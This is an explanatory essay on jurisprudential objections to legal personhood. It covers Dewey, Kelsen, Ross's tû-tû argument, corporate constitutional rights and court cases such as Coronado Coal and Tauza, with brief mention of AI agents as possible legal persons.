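# Objections to the concept of legal personhood for non-human entities: circularity, arbitrariness and the criteria courts use

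## What is a legal person, and what are the objections to the idea?

A legal person is an entity that a legal system treats as a holder of rights and duties in its own name. Human beings are the obvious examples, but every Western legal system also recognises companies, cities and states, and some countries have added particular rivers and idols. The resulting list is strange. New York City's public hospital corporation can go to court in its own name because its founding statute, set out in the New York State Senate's *General powers of the corporation*, gives it the power "to sue and be sued". An elephant cannot go to court, and judges have refused lawyers' requests to treat one as a person, even though an elephant, unlike a corporation, has a brain and can feel pain.

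Lawyers call a human being a natural person and any other legal person an artificial, juristic or juridical person. For much of the twentieth century, few of them thought the idea needed more work. Kurki (2023) notes in *Legal Personhood* that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in a 1953 lecture, reported a common opinion that the controversy over the nature of companies was dead. Campaigns on behalf of animals and rivers, and more recently capable AI systems, have revived the debate about legal personhood.

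### Being human, mattering morally and being a legal person

Being human is a matter of biology. Having moral status means mattering morally for one's own sake, whatever the law says. Legal personhood is a status within a legal system. English uses the word "person" for all three, so arguments easily shift from one meaning to another. Arstein-Kerslake (2024) argues in *Defining Legal Personhood* that both scholars and the law itself often define the terms poorly and conflate them.

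Being a legal person is different from being human or having moral status. Enslaved people in the American South before the Civil War were human and mattered morally as much as anyone, yet the law treated them as property for most purposes (though it did prosecute them for crimes and let them appeal their convictions). A company is a legal person with no biology, and hardly anybody thinks that winding one up wrongs it morally. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, an early treatment of whether an AI system could be a legal person, says that neither legal rights nor moral rights entail the other. American companies have a constitutional right to free speech, for example, but it does not follow that they have a moral right to it. The same facts may still be relevant to both kinds of rights. An elephant's capacity to suffer may be a good reason to give it legal rights,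 but it does not have them until a legal authority grants them.

Judges have sometimes said plainly that being human does not make something a legal person. In *Byrn v. New York City Health & Hospitals Corp*, a guardian for unborn children challenged New York's liberal abortion law before the state's highest court. Writing for the majority, Breitel (1972) accepted that a fetus is human and "unquestionably alive", but held that it was not a legal person, because the legal order need not match the natural one. *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, by the American philosopher John Dewey (1926), gives an older example. The common law used to call a child born outside marriage *filius nullius*, nobody's son. The phrase meant that the child lacked the particular rights the law gave to a son, although no judge doubted that the child had a father.

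### Rights, duties and powers

A right in the strict sense corresponds to somebody else's duty. If a tenant owes a landlord £900 in rent, the landlord's right to the money and the tenant's duty to pay it are the same relation, described from each party's side. A power, by contrast, is the ability to change legal relations by choosing to. A landlord who gives notice to end the lease exercises a power, and so does anyone who signs a contract, makes a will or starts a lawsuit. The American jurist Hohfeld (1919), in *Hohfeld on Rights*, thought that much legal confusion came from assuming that every legal relation reduces to rights and duties.

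Philosophers disagree about what it takes to hold a right. According to the will theory, the holder is whoever can enforce or waive another's duty. According to the interest theory, it is enough that the duty serves the holder's interests. A statute against cruelty plausibly gives an elephant a right on the interest theory, but many will theorists would say that it gives the elephant none, because an elephant can neither demand that people obey the statute nor excuse them from it.

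An adult of sound mind can own a house, sell it, sue a builder for botching the roof, and go to prison for burning the house down to claim the insurance. A baby can also have a house (many civil-law countries let the baby own it directly, while common-law countries tend to use a trust) and can receive damages for an injury. But the baby exercises no legal powers and isn't held responsible for anything. A guardian decides whether to sell the house, brings the lawsuit and pays the property tax. Kurki thinks many civil-law property lawyers would say the duty to pay the tax is the baby's, but argues that it is really the guardian's, because nobody expects the baby to do anything.

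Kurki calls a baby a passive legal person and an adult an active one, and children gradually move from one status to the other. Under Finland's law on religious membership, for example, a young child's custodians decide on the child's membership. From the age of twelve, the child can block a change by refusing written consent. From fifteen, the child can join or leave a religious community with the custodians' written consent, and an adult decides alone.

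A company owns property, makes contracts, sues and gets sued, always through human beings who act for it. It also owes duties, and a court can order it to pay for breaking them. It cannot do everything a human can. Dewey quotes the English legal historian F. W. Maitland's observation that a corporation can neither marry nor be given in marriage. Some of its rights vary by country. The US Supreme Court has held that companies have some constitutional rights, including a right to spend money on political speech during elections.

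An adult, a baby and a company all have the same status, legal personhood, but they have very different rights, duties and powers. The particular set that a legal person has is its legal personality.

Writers don't use "legal personhood" and "legal personality" consistently. Kurki treats them as synonyms. Breitel used "legal personality" for the status of being a legal person. Kirste, in *The Theory and Ethics of the Person in Law*, distinguishes them in another way. He defines personhood as the unity of a legal subject's rights, and personality as the development of a reasonable person's character and abilities, which one special group of those rights protects.

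The incidents of legal personhood are the separate legal positions that usually come with the status, such as owning property, making contracts, suing and being sued. Solum singles out owning property and the capacity to sue and be sued as the usual ones, while Kurki's bundle theory defines legal personhood using a longer list. Standing is the entitlement to bring a particular claim before a court, and a legal person may lack it. An ordinary adult, for example, has no standing to sue over a stranger's broken contract. An animal's difficulty is usually more basic, because it cannot be a party to a lawsuit at all.

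### Gray's definition and three theories of the company

The classic definition comes from the American law professor John Chipman Gray's 1909 book *The Nature and Sources of the Law*. Gray wrote that "person" often means a human being in ordinary speech, but that its technical legal meaning is "a subject of legal rights and duties". This definition does not mention a body, a mind or a soul. Kurki uses the term "orthodox view" for the family of views descended from this approach, which hold that to be a legal person is to hold legal rights or duties. It is hard to say whether the "and" in Gray's definition requires both, since a baby has rights but, on Kurki's analysis, no duties of its own.

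Gray himself was uneasy about how broad the definition was. By Solum's account, he held that calling something a person involves a fiction unless it has intelligence and will, and he saw no point in placing a duty on an object that can neither understand the law nor act on it. Solum replies that making a tree liable for damage from a falling branch would give somebody a reason to have the tree trimmed. Gray had fewer doubts about unborn children. He argued that a child has no will five minutes before birth or five minutes after it, and that the law can attribute a guardian's will to the child in either case. He concluded that each legal system must decide for itself whether to do so.

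If a company has rights and duties, the next question is what kind of thing holds them. Legal scholars have given three classic answers.

The fiction theory holds that only human beings are really persons, and that the law pretends a company is one so that the company can own property and appear in court. Dewey credits Pope Innocent IV with spreading the idea in the thirteenth century, if not with inventing it. Innocent reasoned that a cathedral chapter, the group of clergy attached to a cathedral, had neither a body nor a will, and that the Church therefore could not excommunicate it, only its members individually.

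The aggregate theory holds that a company is just the people who make it up, and that its name is shorthand for them. On this view, a contract with the company is really a contract with its members, and any rights the company has are theirs.

The real entity theory holds that an organised group exists and acts as a unit before the law recognises it, so incorporation does not create the group. The German jurist Otto von Gierke went further and described such a group as a living organism with a will of its own, and Maitland brought the idea to English readers.

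Writers often treat the concession theory as part of the fiction theory. The concession theory holds that a group has only the legal powers the state has granted it. Dewey insisted that the two are distinct, since a state can grant powers to a group that is real. He also found that none of these doctrines had reliably favoured one side in practice. Some people argued that trade unions were real persons in order to make them pay damages, while others used the same theory to protect associations from outside control.

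### How an entity becomes a legal person

An entity can become a legal person through legislation or judicial decision. A legislature can create one in a single sentence. The 1969 New York statute that set up the city's hospital corporation, which Counsel Stack's *New York city health and hospitals corporation* reproduces, declares that the corporation "is hereby created", provides for a board of sixteen directors, and lists the corporation's powers in its next section, including the powers to sue, have a seal and borrow money. General company laws let anyone who files the right papers and pays the fee create a new legal person. A legislature can also confer the status on something that already exists, as New Zealand's parliament did for the Whanganui River in 2017.

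When a claimant seeks a protection that a constitution, statute or common-law rule gives to "persons", a court has to decide whether the word covers the claimant. In the 1880s the US Supreme Court decided that corporations are persons under the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees every person the equal protection of the laws. Lawyers have made the same kind of claim for elephants through habeas corpus, a court procedure for challenging unlawful detention.

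Courts can leave the decision about who counts as a legal person to the legislature. In *Byrn*, Breitel wrote that the law determines what a legal person is, and that in most instances this is a policy question for the legislature, within constitutional limits. Judge Burke, dissenting, answered that the right to life is older than any state and that no legislature may define a living human being out of it. The defendant was a hospital corporation, a legal person that the legislature had created three years earlier. Breitel conceded to critics of the concept that the process of according legal personality is "circular, because it is definitional".

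### The four objections

That concession concerns one of four objections to the concept, which are easy to confuse. A distinction that Claudio Novelli, Giorgio Bongiovanni and Giovanni Sartor drew in 2022, and that Kurki cites, helps to separate them. It is between the conditions under which the law counts an entity as a person, the legal consequences of that status, and the reasons that justify attaching those consequences to those conditions.

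The emptiness objection is that "legal person" is only a label for whatever has legal rights and duties, so calling something a legal person adds nothing to a list of its rights and duties. The circularity objection is that courts give or refuse an entity rights on the ground that it is or is not a person, when having rights is what would make it one. The arbitrariness objection is that legal systems grant personhood to some entities and withhold it from others without any difference between them that could justify doing so. The objection from unstated criteria is that courts rely on some conditions to decide who is a person but seldom state them, so nobody can predict or contest how they will apply to a new kind of entity.

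## Does "legal person" mean anything beyond having legal rights and duties?

If a lawyer says that New York's hospital corporation is a legal person, then on Gray's definition they mean that it has legal rights and duties. Anyone who already knows those rights and duties learns nothing new. Dewey made this point in 1926, though mostly as advice. He wrote that "person" means, roughly, whatever the law makes it mean, and suggested that lawyers could simply use it as a synonym for "right-and-duty-bearing unit", Maitland's description of a corporation. Calling such a unit a person would then be a tautology, and would imply only that it has whatever rights and duties the courts find it to have.

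Dewey compared the legal term "person" to "dry" in "dry wine". Nobody argues that a dry wine must behave like a dry solid, or that wine can't be dry because it is a liquid. He thought the meaning of "person" in conversation, psychology or moral philosophy was just as irrelevant to its meaning in law.

The tautology itself did not bother him, but he thought the trouble started when lawyers assumed that a thing must have certain properties of its own before it can be a legal person. Maitland's phrase sounds neutral, but elsewhere he assumes that a legal person needs a will. The French jurist Léon Michoud insisted that the legal person was a purely legal notion, but then told his readers to ask whether a being had a nature that allowed it to have rights. Anyone who reasons like this has to find something that a grown man, a newborn baby, a charitable foundation and a state all have in common.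 Those who can't find it conclude that companies are fictions, while those who are sure that companies are real look for a group will.

Dewey also thought that the imported ideas did practical harm, a complaint that the American legal scholar Felix Cohen made against judges in the following decade. The idea that a corporation has no soul, and so cannot be guilty of a wrong, let corporations escape some liabilities, even though they still had clear title to their property.

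### Dewey's test for a legal subject

If a person is just whatever has rights and duties, why aren't molecules, trees and tables persons too? Dewey took this objection seriously. He first answered that courts decide cases without agreeing on what a legal subject is, and that English lawyers had used trusts to achieve much of what Continental lawyers achieved with legal persons. But he admitted that this would not satisfy a legal theorist, because courts may be relying on an unstated theory, and a bad theory can produce bad decisions.

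Dewey's fuller answer was to define legal subjects by their practical effects, an approach to definition proposed by the American philosopher Charles Peirce. Philosophers since the Greeks had often defined things by their essence instead. For Dewey, the effects had to be social and had to depend on whether the thing has rights and duties. A tree has social effects, since it can shade a street or fall on a car, but it grows and falls the same way whether or not anybody gives it rights. People and companies behave differently according to their rights and duties. A factory owner who becomes liable for boiler explosions, for instance, has a reason to inspect the boilers. Dewey considered it a question of fact which things respond like this, and only a question of words whether to call them all "persons".

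He treated the will the same way. Judges decide whether somebody acted intentionally by looking at what happened and in what circumstances, without needing to find a separate mental force. Likewise, he argued, a schoolteacher who says that a pupil suffers from "inattention" has not discovered a thing inside the pupil.

A river on its own seems to fail this test, because the Whanganui flows as it did before New Zealand's parliament made it a legal person. The people who act for the river now behave differently, because they can bring claims in its name. A company also acts only through people, so if the test applies to a company together with its directors, it seems fair to apply it to a river together with its guardians.

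Dewey referred to things that act differently, "or have different consequences", depending on their rights. Babies meet this test only under the second condition. Inheriting a house doesn't change how a baby behaves, but it changes what the guardian and any would-be buyers may do. Trees could meet the test in the same way, because neighbours would have to behave differently around a tree that had a right not to be cut down. Dewey's test therefore works well for agents that can respond to the law, but it gives little help with beings that lawmakers might want to protect.

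Some AI systems are more likely than rivers to pass the strict version. In *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*, Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2022) consider only systems that pursue goals autonomously and choose their intermediate steps in response to their physical and social surroundings. They exclude tools such as automatic translators. A translation program would translate a contract the same way whether or not it had rights. But an AI agent that negotiates contracts, and can work out what breaking one would cost, might bargain more cautiously if it had to pay damages from its own funds. Researchers could test whether a given system does this. Even if it clearly did, it would remain an open question whether legal personhood was useful in practice, since the developer might get the same caution by changing the system's instructions.

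### Kelsen's norms, Naffine's cat and Hart's sentences

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen went further than Dewey, who treated the legal person as a unit that has rights and duties. Kelsen identified the legal person with the rights and duties themselves. In a passage that Kurki quotes, he assigns the human being to biology and the person to jurisprudence. The law contains norms about what a particular woman may and must do, and lawyers talk about that set of norms as if it were somebody. For Kelsen, the legal person is this personified set of norms, not the woman herself.

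It follows, as Beran (2013) explains, that there can be no fundamental conceptual difference between a natural person and a juristic one. A human being's legal person is as much a legal construction as a company's. This removes the fiction theory's contrast between human beings and companies. Asking whether an elephant is similar enough to a legal person also becomes pointless, because a legal person is a set of norms, and no animal, human beings included, resembles one. Kelsen's analysis doesn't help to decide whether the law ought to contain more norms that protect elephants.

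Naffine (2003), in *Who are law's persons?*, found legal scholars deeply divided on this question. Some hold that the legal person should match a person in a richer sense, defined by human nature, a soul or the capacity for reason. Others treat the legal person as a pure abstraction, a convenient legal device that consists of rights and duties and needs no body or mind behind them. Gindis, in *Legal Personhood and the Firm*, compares the legal person to a mask, the original meaning of "person", and argues that it is defined only by its capacity to attract legal relations. Any entity could be given that capacity, however, so the definition does not help decide which entities should have it.

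Wiley Rutledge, an American law professor who later joined the US Supreme Court, compared several leading jurists' definitions of legal personality in *Legal Personality* (1929). All of them connected it with legal relations of some kind. But the same jurists disagreed widely when they had to apply the concept to a new situation, so Rutledge found their agreement of little practical use.

Rutledge was criticising Edward Warren, a Harvard professor who argued that courts should never treat a group of people as a "legal unit" without the legislature's consent. Warren defined a legal unit as whatever can acquire a legal right or incur a legal obligation. Rutledge pointed out that "whatever" has no meaning of its own here, so readers must still work out which things have this capacity. Warren also accepted that a legislature could give a group nearly all the advantages of a corporation without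 treating it as a unit, and that the members could approximate some of them by contract. If so, it is hard to see what courts would withhold by refusing a group only the status of a legal unit.

In his inaugural lecture at Oxford, *Definition and theory in jurisprudence*, H. L. A. Hart (1953) advised lawyers to ask when statements about a company are true instead of asking what a company is. *H. L. A. Hart (1907-1992)*, an essay on his work, describes this method as explaining a whole sentence instead of a single word. The philosopher either finds an equivalent sentence that doesn't use the word or, since this is often impossible, states the conditions under which the sentence is true. Jeremy Bentham had used the same approach more than a century before Bertrand Russell made it famous.

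The sentence "Northfield Ltd owes its printer £400" is true if somebody has registered a company of that name, an employee with the necessary authority ordered £400 of leaflets, the printer delivered them and nobody has paid. A court can check each of these facts without deciding whether Northfield is a fiction, a group of people or an organism. Hart's approach also shows that the emptiness objection can go too far. A sentence about a legal person can be true or false, and people can lose money by getting it wrong, even if the words "legal person" name no mysterious object.

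Another reply to the objection draws on civil law, where lawyers often define a legal person as something with the capacity to hold rights, whether or not it holds any yet. A company registered this morning may own and owe nothing, but a bank that hears it is a legal person learns that it can open an account. Kurki accepts that this definition makes sense in private law, where people acquire rights through transactions, but he thinks it makes less sense elsewhere. To protect somebody from assault, a legislature only has to make it a crime to hit them. Declaring that the victim can hold rights under criminal law would add nothing. Even for the new company, spelling out the capacity means listing rules about what it would own or owe if certain things happened, so "legal person" is still an abbreviation for rules, many of them conditional.

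### Ross's imaginary island

In "Tû-Tû", an essay published in Danish in 1951 and in English in 1957, the Danish jurist Alf Ross showed how useful such an abbreviation can be. Brożek reconstructs the argument in *On tû-tû*. Ross imagines a South Pacific tribe, the Noît-cif, who believe that anyone who meets his mother-in-law, kills a totem animal or eats the chief's food becomes "tû-tû". Anyone who is tû-tû must undergo a purification ceremony.

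Ross argues that the word "tû-tû" refers to nothing. If it means having done one of the three forbidden things, the rule that whoever eats the chief's food is tû-tû means only that whoever eats the chief's food has done a forbidden thing, which the tribe already knew. If it means having to undergo purification, the rule that anyone who is tû-tû must undergo purification becomes trivial. Nor can the word have a different meaning in each rule, because the tribe could then no longer combine the rules to conclude that a man who ate the chief's food needs purifying.

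The word still reduces the number of rules the tribe needs. Suppose there are three ways of becoming tû-tû and three consequences, including being unfit for hunting and for combat. Without the word, the tribe would need nine rules, one linking each way to each consequence. The word reduces this to six, three about how someone becomes tû-tû and three about what follows. Ross thought that "ownership" works the same way. It connects the ways of acquiring a thing, such as buying or inheriting it, with the things an owner may do, such as selling it or giving it away.

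His example was ownership, but the argument also fits legal personhood. A legal system might have five ways of becoming a legal person: birth, registration as a company, an act of parliament, a royal charter and an international treaty. Each might have the same eight consequences: a legal person can own property, make contracts, inherit, sue, be sued, owe tax, receive compensation for harm and be required to pay it. Without the term "legal person", the legislature would need 5 × 8 = 40 rules, such as "anyone born alive can own property". With the term, it would need 13: five about who is a legal person and eight about what follows from being one. Both versions would give everybody the same rights and duties.

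Real legal systems are less uniform, and the saving shrinks when consequences differ by kind of person. Novelli and colleagues describe several "personality statuses". Human beings have the broadest, companies have one that mainly covers economic relations, and unborn children, animals or rivers may have narrower ones still. Suppose that only some of the eight consequences apply to all five kinds of person, and that each of the others applies to just two. The legislature then has to state the others separately.

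| Consequences common to all five kinds | Rules without the term | Rules with the term | Rules saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | 13 | 27 |
| 5 | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| 3 | 25 | 18 | 7 |
| 1 | 19 | 20 | −1 |

If there are *m* ways of becoming a legal person and *c* consequences common to every kind of person, the term "legal person" replaces *m* × *c* rules with *m* + *c*, which is (*m* − 1)(*c* − 1) − 1 fewer. When there is only one common consequence, the term adds a rule.

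Lawyers can also abbreviate to some extent with narrower terms such as "company" and "natural person", each of which has its own set of legal consequences. "Legal person" is then most useful for describing what the different kinds of person share. Novelli and colleagues say that lawyers who talk about legal personality without qualification usually mean the general ability to acquire economic rights and obligations, such as those that come from contracts, and both human beings and companies have this ability. The shorthand is therefore very useful in commercial law but much less useful in family law, where the rules on marriage don't apply to companies.

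Brożek thinks Ross's argument proves too much. Suppose the Noît-cif count lions, tigers and albino animals as totem animals and worship totem animals with sacrifices. By Ross's reasoning, "totem animal" would refer to nothing either. Neither would "food", if the tribe had a rule that people must share food. Ross plainly thought those words referred to something. Brożek concludes that the argument can't show that a legal term is meaningless. At most it shows that someone who doesn't believe in invisible legal entities can consistently keep using words like "ownership". That seems right, and it means Ross's example is better evidence that "legal person" is useful than that it refers to nothing.

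Brożek also thinks Ross underrated that usefulness. A linking term ties scattered rules together, which makes them easier to learn and remember, and it can guide decisions in new cases. He imagines a man who kills an animal that is not a totem but is the chief's only source of meat. The tribe's elders have no rule for this, but they would probably decide that the man is tû-tû, because his act closely resembles both killing a totem animal and eating the chief's food. Similarly, a legislature that wants to regulate intellectual property can adapt the existing rules of ownership.

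A legislature that invents a new form of company can simply declare it a legal person. But deciding whether a river or an AI system is a legal person by comparing it with existing ones requires some idea of why those count, and people disagree about that. Someone who thinks companies are legal persons because people need them for trade will extend the term to different things than someone who thinks it is because companies can make decisions.

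### Corporate constitutional rights

American constitutional law is a good place to test whether calling something a person affects what courts do, because the Fourteenth Amendment protects every "person". Many Americans believe the effect is large. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that companies have the same right as individuals to spend money on election advertisements. Occupy Wall Street protesters blamed the ruling on the doctrine that corporations are persons, and a proposed constitutional amendment would restrict constitutional rights to natural persons.

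*Corporate Person-hood and Constitutional Rights for Corporations*, a historical study of the Supreme Court's most important cases on corporate rights, finds that personhood was not central to the growth of those rights. In the *Citizens United* majority opinion, Justice Kennedy describes corporations as associations of citizens, never as people, and reasons that citizens keep their right to political speech when they act together. This is close to the aggregate theory, which holds that a corporation is just its members. A court that followed Kennedy's reasoning could deny that a corporation is a person and still protect the speech of the people in it.

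The pattern goes back to the Court's first case on the constitutional rights of corporations, in 1809. Georgia had taxed the Savannah branch of the Bank of the United States, and when the Bank refused to pay, a tax collector named Peter Deveaux seized the money. The Bank sued in federal court under a clause that covers disputes between citizens of different states. Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that a corporation was "certainly not a citizen", but he let the case proceed based on the rights of the Bank's members, who were citizens.

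Deveaux's lawyer stressed that the Bank was a separate legal person. He argued that it had sued in its own name for its own property, and so could not borrow the citizenship of its members. If the Court had agreed, the Bank might well have lost. According to the study, in the few cases where the Court did treat a corporation as a person in its own right, it usually gave the corporation fewer rights than its members had, on the ground that an artificial person need not have every right a human has.

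Ten years later, in the *Dartmouth College* case, the Court stopped New Hampshire from rewriting a college's charter. Marshall called a corporation "an artificial being", which some readers take as an endorsement of corporate personhood. The study interprets the case differently, because Marshall then based the decision on the rights of the trustees and of the donors whose place the college had taken.

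The railroad cases of the 1880s are the hardest to fit into this account, because the railroad's lawyers argued that a company was a "person" under the Fourteenth Amendment. The study calls the role of personhood in these cases ambiguous and easy to exaggerate. Dewey gave it more weight. He thought that American courts called corporations artificial but still granted them all the natural rights of an individual because they were legal persons. The study is the better guide to how often judges reasoned that way, since it goes through the cases one by one, while Dewey made his remark in passing.

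Deveaux's lawyer used "person" to claim that the Bank's rights and duties belonged to the Bank and not to its members. The term conveys the same thing in ordinary company law. A customer who slips on a wet floor in a Starbucks can sue the company but not its shareholders. Someone who knew only that there was a right to compensation, and that somebody had a duty to pay it, would not know whose money was at stake. Calling the company a legal person identifies who must pay, so the term isn't quite as empty as the objection suggests. Still, a full list of the rights and duties that named the holder of each would contain the same information.

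The word also matters when a statute uses it to set a condition. Between the 1860s and the 1920s, women in Britain and Canada went to court over laws that opened offices and professions to "persons". Naffine's *Policing the Legal Person* (2024) describes the claim of Gwyneth Bebb, who had earned top marks in law at Oxford and wanted to sit the solicitors' examinations. The Solicitors Act of 1843 used the word "person", but in 1913 the Court of Appeal held that it did not cover women, because women had never been attorneys. In 1929 the Privy Council, then the highest court for Canadian cases, held that women were "persons" who could sit in Canada's Senate. To those who asked why the word should include women, Lord Sankey replied, "why should it not". Women's eligibility depended on the word, but its meaning did not settle the cases. The judges who excluded women relied on past practice, which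 Lord Sankey dismissed as a relic of more barbarous days.

### Reasons for conferring the status

A label can be convenient without giving anyone a reason to apply it. Ross's tribe could add "whoever whistles at night is tû-tû" to its rules and use the word as easily as before, but the elders couldn't judge from its meaning whether the new rule was a good one. Novelli and colleagues likewise argue that the reasons for conferring legal personality have to come from elsewhere, such as social values or the purposes of the law. A more demanding definition, like Kurki's requirement of a large number of particular rights and duties, makes the label more informative, but a legislature would still need a reason to confer them.

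Suppose someone proposes making an AI purchasing agent a legal person, so that a supplier can recover money from the agent's own funds when the agent places a disastrous order that nobody could have foreseen. An opponent replies that the agent's manufacturer should pay, or the user who profits from the agent. They are arguing about who should bear a loss, and they could have the whole argument without using the words "legal person".

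## Do courts reason in a circle when they decide who is a person?

Unlike people debating what the law should be, judges often can't avoid the term "legal person", because the rules they apply depend on it. Under one traditional rule, only a legal person can sue or be sued in its own name. When somebody sues a kind of body that no statute has classified, the court has to decide whether that rule lets the case go ahead.

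The circularity that Breitel conceded in *Byrn* is harmless when a legislature creates a legal person, because the legislature is granting a status rather than proving that it already exists. New York's legislature didn't have to prove that its hospital corporation could sue before saying that it could. But a court is supposed to give reasons. If the parties disagree about whether an entity has a person's rights, the judge can't settle the matter by saying that it has them because it is a person.

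### The argument in three steps

Legal scholars call this the circularity problem, and they usually have in mind an argument like the following one about a trade union:

1. Only legal persons can sue.
2. This union can sue.
3. Therefore, this union is a legal person.

The argument is logically valid, since anyone who accepts the first two lines has to accept the third. It is circular if one of its premises rests on its conclusion. The three lines don't show whether one does, because that depends on why the court believes the union can sue.

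Suppose only members may borrow from a private library, and somebody concludes that Ruth is a member because she may borrow. If the library's committee has given Ruth written permission to borrow, the conclusion is well founded. If she has borrowed books for ten years without objection, it has some support, although perhaps nobody ever checked. But if the librarian lets her borrow only because he assumes she is a member, her borrowing is no evidence of membership.

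Courts can use the same ways to support the claim that a union can sue. One is to cite a statute. The federal labour statute quoted in a judgment on Justia provides that a union "may sue or be sued as an entity", and that anyone who wins money from the union can collect only from its assets, not from its members. A judge who relies on this statute needs no theory of personhood. The three-step argument is then sound, but it adds very little, because the legislature has already decided who can sue and who pays.

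A judge who argues that a union is a legal person because it can sue is reasoning in a circle only if the judge's sole reason for thinking it can sue is that it is a legal person. Anyone who doubted that the union is a legal person would then have the same reason to doubt that it can sue. The judge may instead point out that unions have been going to court for decades. Anyone can check this historical claim, so relying on it isn't circular, though it is weak evidence if no earlier court considered whether unions could sue.

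### Suing a union for a riot

In 1914 Franklin Bache, who managed a group of coal mines in western Arkansas, tried to run them with non-union labour. In April union miners beat his guards and drove out his workers. In July a large armed force attacked the main mine, burned and dynamited the plant, and took several employees prisoner. A gunman then murdered two of the prisoners. The receivers of the mining companies sued the United Mine Workers of America, its District No. 21, 27 local unions and 65 individuals. The jury awarded $200,000, which the trial court tripled under antitrust law.

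In *United Mine Workers v. Coronado Coal* (1922), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether coal companies could sue unincorporated unions in the unions' own names. The common law treated such an association as a kind of partnership, so a claimant had to sue the members by name and collect from each of them.

Chief Justice Taft held that unions could be sued, and most of his reasons did not depend on whether a union is a person. The national union had more than 400,000 members, borrowed money from banks, and in his view was as unified as any corporation. Legislatures already treated unions as lawful bodies. Many states protected the union label from counterfeiters, and Congress had offered national unions incorporation in 1886 and later exempted them from certain taxes. If the victims of a violent strike had to sue 400,000 people separately, they would have no practical remedy. Taft also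 cited the English *Taff Vale* case of 1901, in which the trial judge had refused to believe that Parliament meant to let unions own great wealth and act through agents without answering for the harm they did. Finally, the antitrust statute listed "associations" among the parties that claimants could sue.

One of Taft's reasons comes closer to the suspect argument. He noted that in many reported lawsuits by and against unions, nobody had questioned the right to treat unions as "artificial persons capable of suing and being sued". This resembles Ruth's ten years of borrowing. Earlier litigants may have stayed silent only because they had no reason to object or didn't think of it. But the judgment would stand without this point, so it isn't circular as a whole.

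The Arkansas Supreme Court had recently reached the opposite conclusion in another case against the United Mine Workers, and Taft replied that its view did not bind the federal courts. Both courts knew what a union was and what it did, but they disagreed about how the law should treat it. This suggests that whether the union could sue was a question judges had to decide and justify, rather than a fact they could look up.

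Taft called the question "merely a procedural matter". He reasoned that every member who had joined in the unlawful damage was already liable, so the only issue was whether claimants could reach the strike fund. That seems to understate what he was deciding. A miner in another town who had opposed the violence owed the companies nothing, but letting claimants reach the fund put the dues he had paid into it at risk.

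The unions could be sued, but the Court did not hold them liable. It found that the national union had neither authorised nor paid for the strike. It also found that District No. 21 was behind the attack, but the evidence did not show a conspiracy against interstate commerce, as the antitrust claim required. According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *Coronado Coal Co. v. United Mine Workers of America*, a later ruling went against District No. 21, and the union settled in 1927 for $27,500.

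### A list of capacities in Puerto Rico

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Puerto Rico v. Russell & Co* (1933) looks more circular at first. Russell & Co was a *sociedad en comandita*, a civil-law business association similar to a limited partnership. Puerto Rico sued it in a local court for unpaid charges on its land. The members, none of whom lived in Puerto Rico, had the case moved to the federal court there. That court could hear the case based on where the parties lived only if the members, not the *sociedad*, were the real defendants.

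Justice Stone held that the *sociedad* was the defendant. He observed that it was a juridical person that could make contracts, own property, do business, and sue and be sued in its own name. It could outlive its members if its articles said so, and its creditors had first claim on its assets. A critic might object that Stone had to assume the *sociedad* was a person to conclude that it could own property.

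Stone knew that a *sociedad* had these capacities because Puerto Rico's codes said so, and he cited the Civil Code or the Code of Commerce for each one. The codes also declared outright that a *sociedad* is a juridical person. Stone wrote that the capacities "give content to" that declaration, and he did not use them to prove it.

Stone still needed the list, because he had to decide whether federal courts should treat a *sociedad* like a corporation, whose own home counts for jurisdiction, or like a partnership, whose members' homes count. Because a legislature can call anything a juridical person, the Court had reason to ask how much the label meant in Puerto Rico before giving it effect in federal law. Anyone who only tallied the criteria in the opinion would record "can sue and be sued" as a ground for personhood and miss that this capacity came from a statute.

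### Where is a corporation?

Felix Cohen thought circular reasoning went far beyond cases about who is a person. He complained that judges treat legal concepts as things they discover, and so avoid explaining their choices. One decision he criticized was the New York Court of Appeals' *Tauza v Susquehanna Coal Co* (1917), which was about where a company is, not whether it is a person.

George Tauza sued a Pennsylvania coal company in New York. The company's main office, in Philadelphia, approved every sale and received every payment. But the company rented offices in Manhattan, with eleven desks, a sales agent and eight salesmen, whose orders brought a steady flow of coal into the state. Judge Cardozo wrote that there was "no precise test" of how much business a company must do in New York before its courts can hear a case against it. The company must do enough for the court to say that it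 "is here", and "if it is here it may be served" with court papers.

*Where is Felix Cohen When We Need Him?* (Hasnas, 2010) recounts Cohen's objection to a court asking where a corporation is. Nobody has ever seen a corporation, Cohen wrote, so the question resembles asking how many angels can stand on the point of a needle. He thought the court should have asked how hard it is for injured people to sue a company in its home state, how hard it is for companies to defend lawsuits in many states, and which side should bear the expense.

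Cardozo's reasoning isn't circular, because he meant more by "here" than "connected closely enough with New York for its courts to hear the case". The company had to do business in New York with some permanence and continuity, which anyone could check by counting the desks and the coal shipments. He also said that the amount of business needed might be different under the statutes on licensing out-of-state companies, because those raised a separate worry about interference with interstate commerce. Adjusting a test to the purpose of the rule is close to what Cohen recommended. The opinion still has a serious gap, because it doesn't explain why selling coal in New York should oblige the company to answer there for a claim unconnected with those sales.

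Courts still think of a company as something with a location. The US Supreme Court now asks whether a company is "at home" in a state. Syfert's *Tauza v. Susquehanna Coal Co*, which tracks later citations of the case, quotes a federal appeals court that in 2014 noticed some tension between this requirement and Cardozo's test.

### Protected because valuable, valuable because protected

The law of trade names offers a better example of a circle. *Transcendental Nonsense and the Functional Approach* (Cohen, 1935) describes how courts reasoned that a firm creates something valuable when its advertising makes customers respond to a name, that a valuable thing is property, and that the law should protect property from people who try to take it. A soap maker could therefore stop its competitors from using the word "Palmolive".

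Cohen replied that the word is valuable to the firm only because courts stop others from using it. If every soap maker could print "Palmolive" on its boxes, the word would be worth no more to one firm than a convenient size of box. Judges would then say it wasn't property and refuse to protect it. He considered this "opposite vicious circle" as good, or as bad, as the first.

The circularity is causal as well as logical. Protecting the word makes it valuable to its owner, and refusing protection keeps it from being valuable, so either decision creates evidence for the premise behind it. Cohen exaggerates a little, because a popular name can earn money for its first user until competitors copy it. But a court still can't justify protection by pointing to value that the protection would create.

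Decisions about personhood can work the same way. A court that lets a union sue helps create a record of unions suing, and later courts may cite that record as if it were independent evidence.

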